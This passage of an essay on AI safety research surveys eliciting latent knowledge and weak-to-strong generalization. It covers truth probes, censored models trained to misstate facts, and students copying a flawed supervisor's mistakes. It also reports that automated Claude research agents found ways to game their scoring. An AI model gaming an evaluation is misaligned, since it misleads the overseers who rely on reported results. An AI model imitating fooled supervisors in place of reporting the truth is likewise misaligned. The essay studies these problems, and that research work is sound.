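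The researchers trained probes only on Alice's questions from the easiest quarter of each dataset. These examples fit two rules equally well, "report what is true" and "report what the model is about to say", because Alice says what is true. The researchers then tested the probes on Bob's questions from the hardest quarter, where the two rules give different answers.

They measured how often each probe rated a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, where 0.5 is chance. A probe that followed Bob's answers scored 0.53 on average, and one trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts scored 0.87. The best method trained on Alice's easy questions scored 0.79, recovering 75% of the difference. So the probe mostly followed the truth on questions that were harder than the training questions and that the model answered wrongly.

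Probes on the middle layers tended to track the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked the model's upcoming output. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well as on the best layer, a choice that requires no labels for the hard questions. Without such a rule, a developer could choose a probe that scores well on easy questions but repeats the model's errors on hard ones. The fine-tuning also matters, because it gave each model correct answers for Alice alongside Bob's wrong ones, so representing the truth remained useful for the task. A model trained only to give answers that mistaken supervisors approve of might represent the truth in a way that is harder to probe.

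A later test of probes, in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), had less favourable results. The researchers trained a probe on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to pick the correct one of two solutions to a word problem. In one version, the prompt said that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, which an honest probe should ignore. Accuracy fell when such a distraction was prominent enough in the model's activations, and every existing method they tried did significantly worse on their new datasets than on ordinary ones. On political statements, most methods sorted by political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual correctness. The researchers argue that earlier datasets gave overly optimistic results because they contained nothing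 more prominent than truth. Combining easy labels with methods that need no labels only partly helped.

The experiment closest to Christiano's original design uses censored models. Chinese developers train some models to avoid or misstate politically sensitive facts, but the models occasionally answer correctly, which shows that they have learned these facts. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) wrote 90 questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen protests and collected more than 1,500 facts that good answers might mention. They then fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on examples of honesty unrelated to these subjects, such as admitting to an earlier deception.

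Over ten answers per question, this training raised the share of facts the smaller model revealed from 26% to 73%. The training data contained none of these facts, so the model must have learned them earlier. Fine-tuning on ordinary chat data also made the models more truthful, though less so than the honesty data, so some of the improvement may come from damage to the censorship rather than from a general habit of honesty. Probes trained on unrelated statements could also detect many of the false answers, which is more evidence that the models represent the truth even when they don't state it. No method removed the falsehoods completely.

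These models could answer truthfully before they were trained to hide certain events, and plenty of pretraining text describes those events accurately. Restoring their honesty may therefore be much easier than training a model to be honest about facts that only an AI has worked out.

### Who writes the answer key

Researchers can score a hard question only if somebody can answer it. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) works within this limit by proposing tasks that specialists can do but unaided non-specialists can't. The non-specialists supervise the AI, and the specialists check whether the supervision worked. Experiments that use school grade levels follow a similar plan, with third-grade questions standing for what we can check and college questions for what we can't.

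A high score in such an experiment rules out some bad reporters. For example, a model that answered like a third-grader would fail college physics. But a model that answered like the person who wrote the college answer key would get full marks while still being a human simulator. In ELK's terms, it would fail on the first question that person got wrong. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to questions for which almost no amount of human effort produces reliable labels. Clymer and colleagues note that a model could do well on all their tasks by imitating human judgment.

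Pretraining makes it harder to rule out that a model is imitating an expert, because a language model was trained on a great deal of expert writing and may be able to imitate an expert easily. The test questions may also have been in its pretraining data. Hase and colleagues couldn't check this for their hard questions, so the model might have been recalling answers. Low scores are easier to interpret, provided researchers have shown by other means that the model knows the answer.

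The quirky models avoid part of the problem, since the probe had to disagree with Bob when he was mistaken. But the researchers chose Bob's mistakes and knew the right answers. Arithmetic comes closest to providing right answers that don't depend on people, though anyone with a calculator could work them out. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing models on predicting the next word of a text, which language models already do better than people. The right answer is the word that actually comes next in the text, so a model that imitated human guesses would do worse than one that reported its own.

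## Experiments with supervisors that make mistakes

Developers can't always tell which questions people answer reliably, so in practice the baseline's training data would include some wrong labels. In weak-to-strong experiments, a less capable supervisor labels every example, including those it gets wrong, and a more capable student learns from the labels.

If the supervisor's mistakes are predictable, copying the supervisor fits the labels better than telling the truth. Friedl and colleagues' theorem on learnable mistakes covers only students that earn the highest possible reward, so experiments are needed to measure how much real students copy the supervisor.

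### Measuring how far the student gets

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI set out the design that later studies follow. They used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of an AI with more knowledge than people have. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and then fine-tuned the large model on those labels, mistakes included. They also fine-tuned a copy of the large model on correct labels. That copy's accuracy is the ceiling, which stands for the large model's full knowledge of the task.

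The performance gap recovered (PGR) shows where the student ends up between its supervisor and the ceiling:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5. A student that copies its supervisor exactly has a PGR of 0, and one that matches the ceiling has a PGR of 1.

Students with the same PGR can copy different numbers of the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose the supervisor gets 40 of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong. A student could reach 70% accuracy by correcting 10 of those mistakes and copying the other 30, so it would agree with the supervisor on 90 questions. It could also reach 70% by correcting 20 mistakes and making 10 new ones, so it would agree on only 70. A student that was always right would agree on 60. Burns and colleagues therefore measured agreement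 with the supervisor as well as accuracy.

### GPT-2-level supervision of GPT-4

The experiments used models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude, the smallest roughly as capable as GPT-2. The students almost always outperformed their supervisors, but the margin varied by task.

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets, on subjects such as ethics and common sense | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | An added "confidence loss" |
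| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 for some small gaps | Passing the labels up through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | Usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | First training the student on the text of the answers, without the ratings |

The weakest results came from the preference task, the closest of the three to how developers train chatbots. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback will probably scale poorly to AI more capable than people.

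The confidence loss lets the student overrule its supervisor. Ordinary fine-tuning pulls each of the student's predictions towards the weak label. The confidence loss pulls it towards a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × the student's own answer, rounded to 1 (yes) or 0 (no).

For the largest students, α rises from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 and the student leans towards "yes", the final target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8, so the student can keep its answer. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the method raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The students also copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. For smaller students, the method did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

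But the confidence loss strengthens whatever answer the student already leans towards. This helps when the student leans towards the truth, but if the student leaned towards what people would say, the loss would make it more confident in that.

### Making the supervisor easy to copy

With ordinary fine-tuning, students often agreed with their supervisors at a rate noticeably higher than the supervisors' accuracy, so they were copying some mistakes. Larger students copied fewer mistakes, which seems encouraging for honesty. But it could also mean that large models have trouble predicting the mistakes peculiar to small ones, since pretraining didn't train them to do so.

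Burns and colleagues tested this by making the supervisor trivial to imitate. They ended every prompt with the supervisor's verdict ("I think this is correct" or "I think this is incorrect") and asked what the student thought. The student could now match every label by repeating a word from the prompt. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary fine-tuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. Results with the confidence loss varied considerably by task, and it still gave worthwhile gains on several.

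This is the most direct test of the human simulator in these experiments, and training produced students that copied their supervisor. The students had the same knowledge as before, and the labels were just as accurate. The only change was that copying had become easy.

The test is extreme, though. A real human simulator has to work out what a person would conclude, which may be about as hard as working out the truth. The labels also contained mistakes, so copying gave a lower loss than honesty. In ARC's main argument the labels are perfect, so neither reporter has that advantage. The result therefore doesn't show which reporter training on the baseline's own data would find.

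A milder version of the test used science questions and simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. The supervisor could use only some of the features in those activations, while the student could use all of them and so could reproduce the supervisor's verdicts perfectly. The student ended up hardly more accurate than the supervisor. When the researchers replaced the supervisor's mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student was far more accurate than its labels. When they added random mistakes to the supervisor's own, the student filtered out the random ones but kept the systematic ones, which brought it back to roughly the supervisor's original accuracy.

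The same held when they fine-tuned whole models on sets of labels that were equally accurate but had errors in different places. When the wrong labels were on the longest questions, the student soon learned this easy pattern. Accuracy often kept improving throughout training if the errors were scattered at random. A supervisor's error rate is therefore a poor predictor of what the student will learn. Human mistakes are rarely random, since people tend to be fooled in the same way, for example when they watch a well-staged theft.

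### How human supervision would differ

Burns and colleagues give two main reasons their experiments may be too optimistic. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they learn from human text. For such models, copying a human supervisor could be closer to the trivial case than to the ordinary one. Second, as in the easy-to-hard experiments, the students had probably seen many of the tasks during pretraining.

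They checked the second point with image models pretrained without any labels. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which was right 56.6% of the time. One student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of about 0.42. Weak labels can therefore draw out knowledge that a model didn't get from human answers, at least for recognising objects in photographs. People can easily name these objects, so the experiment doesn't test concepts that people lack.

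To use the approach on AI more capable than people, Burns and colleagues would also need several assumptions to hold. The pretrained model must not already be deceptive. A concept such as honesty must be natural enough to the model for training to bring it out. The gap between supervisor and student must not be too wide (they suggest perhaps four orders of magnitude of effective computation). They don't claim these assumptions are true. One check they propose is to have third-grade children supervise today's strongest models.

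### Why students correct some mistakes and inherit others

Theoretical work from 2026 helps to explain the results on different kinds of mistakes. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analyse a student that keeps its internal features fixed and learns only how to combine them. Some of the supervisor's error can be expressed with those features and some can't. In the simplest case, with errors measured as average squares,

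student's error = *A* + the part of the supervisor's error that the student can express,

where *A* is the error the student would have even with correct labels. The student drops the part it can't express, and it beats the supervisor when that part is larger than *A*. In one of their examples, the supervisors' average error is 5 in two different situations, but the student ends up with an error of 3 in one and 6 in the other.

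Under the formula, a student that could express everything would have *A* = 0 and would inherit the supervisor's error in full. The improvement comes from limits on what the student can express, and a model trained on a vast amount of human writing may be able to express most human mistakes.

Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, also conclude that more labels from the supervisor can make the student worse. In their first model, the student and supervisor are linear models of the same kind, each with *p* adjustable numbers. A student that sees *p* or more of the supervisor's labels reproduces the supervisor exactly. With fewer labels, it recovers only part of what the supervisor learned, and under some conditions it loses more of the error than of the useful signal. With too few, it may lose too much of the signal.

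Burns and colleagues saw the same pattern in language models. When the gap between supervisor and student was wide, the student's accuracy often rose and then began to fall before the student had gone through the training data once. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised PGR by 0.15 compared with training to the end, but they could find the peak only by checking against correct labels.

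Both theories treat the student's features as fixed, whereas fine-tuning a language model changes them. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, let the features change. Pretraining gives their student rough information about where the right feature lies, and they prove that training on weak labels can then lead it to the feature itself. This is closer to what ELK needs, but the proof assumes that the supervisor has already learned the right feature almost exactly, so it doesn't cover a supervisor that lacks the concept.

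### Better methods, and what they need

If only some labels are wrong, developers can try to remove those. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network to score how likely each of the supervisor's labels is to be correct, based on the supervisor's activations. They then train the student only on the highest-scoring labels. On multiple-choice questions, students trained this way performed statistically indistinguishably from students trained on correct labels in five of eight model pairs, and better in one. The small network was itself trained on correct labels for a different set of questions, and it became less reliable when the task format changed.

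If this kind of filtering works perfectly, it leaves only questions that the supervisor answered correctly, as in the baseline. An honest student and one that imitates the supervisor again do equally well on these questions.

The largest reported improvement came from automated research at Anthropic. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a supervisor with 0.5 billion parameters to train a student with 4 billion to judge which of two chatbot answers is better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then spent five days proposing and testing their own methods and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents also found ways to game the scoring.

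Several of the agents' methods rely on the student's own judgment. One, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, combines that estimate with the student's preference, and retrains the student on the corrected labels. Another, with a PGR of 0.93, looks for a direction in the student's activations that seems to represent truth. It then rewards the student for being confident and for giving the same verdict when the two answers are swapped.

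The agents could submit predictions for scoring without limit, so the 0.97 partly reflects selecting whatever happened to do well on that test. Results on new tasks are better evidence. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics and made the student worse on code. When Wen and colleagues tried the 0.78 method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a percentage point, which is within the noise. They think the larger model's preferences, as measured, were too weak to correct the labels, and that a better way of eliciting them might help.

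The agents also had access to a server that compared their students' answers with the correct ones, which ELK doesn't allow. Li and Cai show why this matters by constructing two situations that no procedure can reliably distinguish without at least a few correct labels, because everything else a developer could observe is the same in both. Training on a certain supervisor's labels lowers the error by 3 in one situation and raises it by 1 in the other. For questions that no human can answer, developers would have to choose a method using easier questions and hope that it carries over, as in the ELK baseline.

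### Telling the model who is judging

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* reports two small experiments on whether a model trained with descriptions of flawed evaluators will answer well for a better one.

In the first experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on political writing from four viewpoints, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, with each text labelled by viewpoint. They then asked the model for answers under a new label, "unbiased". It treated opposite sides of an issue even-handedly in 64.8% of cases, compared with 49.8% after training without labels and 49.4% after training with randomly assigned labels. The original model scored 82.0% before this training, so the labels prevented a little under half of the drop caused by the biased data. The researchers treat the scores as a rough indication because an AI model did the grading and a closely related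 model had written the training texts.

In the second experiment, a model had to say whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was correct. The reward for wrongly agreeing with the user varied, and a label gave the evaluator's "suggestibility" as a percentage. When the researchers set the label to 0%, lower than any in training, 21.6% of the model's verdicts wrongly agreed with the user, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels. Only about half of the users' answers were incorrect, so that model agreed with nearly every incorrect one. Six of the nine training runs worked well, but the other three left the model as sycophantic as before.

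The second result looks more like ELK, since the model gave truthful answers for an evaluator that wasn't in its training data. However, wrongly agreeing earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points in training, while correctly disagreeing always earned 1, so honesty already earned more with about half of the training evaluators. The model only had to extend that trend. In ARC's hard cases, every available evaluator is fooled, and no label in training would be paired with a reward for the truth.

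### Accuracy and honesty

PGR measures how often the student is right. Unless the ceiling captures what the model believes, this doesn't show whether the student is honest. Like the measure that Hase and colleagues used, the ceiling may miss some of the model's knowledge.

A student with a PGR near 1 can't be an exact simulator of its supervisor, but it could be simulating someone better informed. In OpenAI's preference task, for example, the "correct" labels were human ratings, so a student that predicted the raters perfectly would have gotten the highest possible score.

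A high PGR also doesn't show that the student learned much from the weak labels. In one of the comparisons by Uzunoğlu and colleagues, the supervisor scored 52.6% and the student trained on correct labels scored 87.0%. The student had scored 79.4% before any fine-tuning, which would already be a PGR of (79.4 − 52.6) / (87.0 − 52.6) = 0.78. Their own measure counts only improvement over the untrained student, so the untrained student would score 0 on it. A model that gives true answers without much training is good news, but a high PGR is then little evidence about whether its honesty would survive training on human mistakes.

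An average can also hide the cases that matter most. Suppose human supervisors miss 50 thefts in 1,000 SmartVault scenes and a student trained on correct labels would miss none. A student with a PGR of 0.97 would miss one or two. That would be a large improvement if the scenes came up at random, but the SmartVault's search may select exactly the thefts that the student misses. Burns and colleagues tested their students on fixed sets of questions and list resistance to this kind of search as a problem still to be studied.
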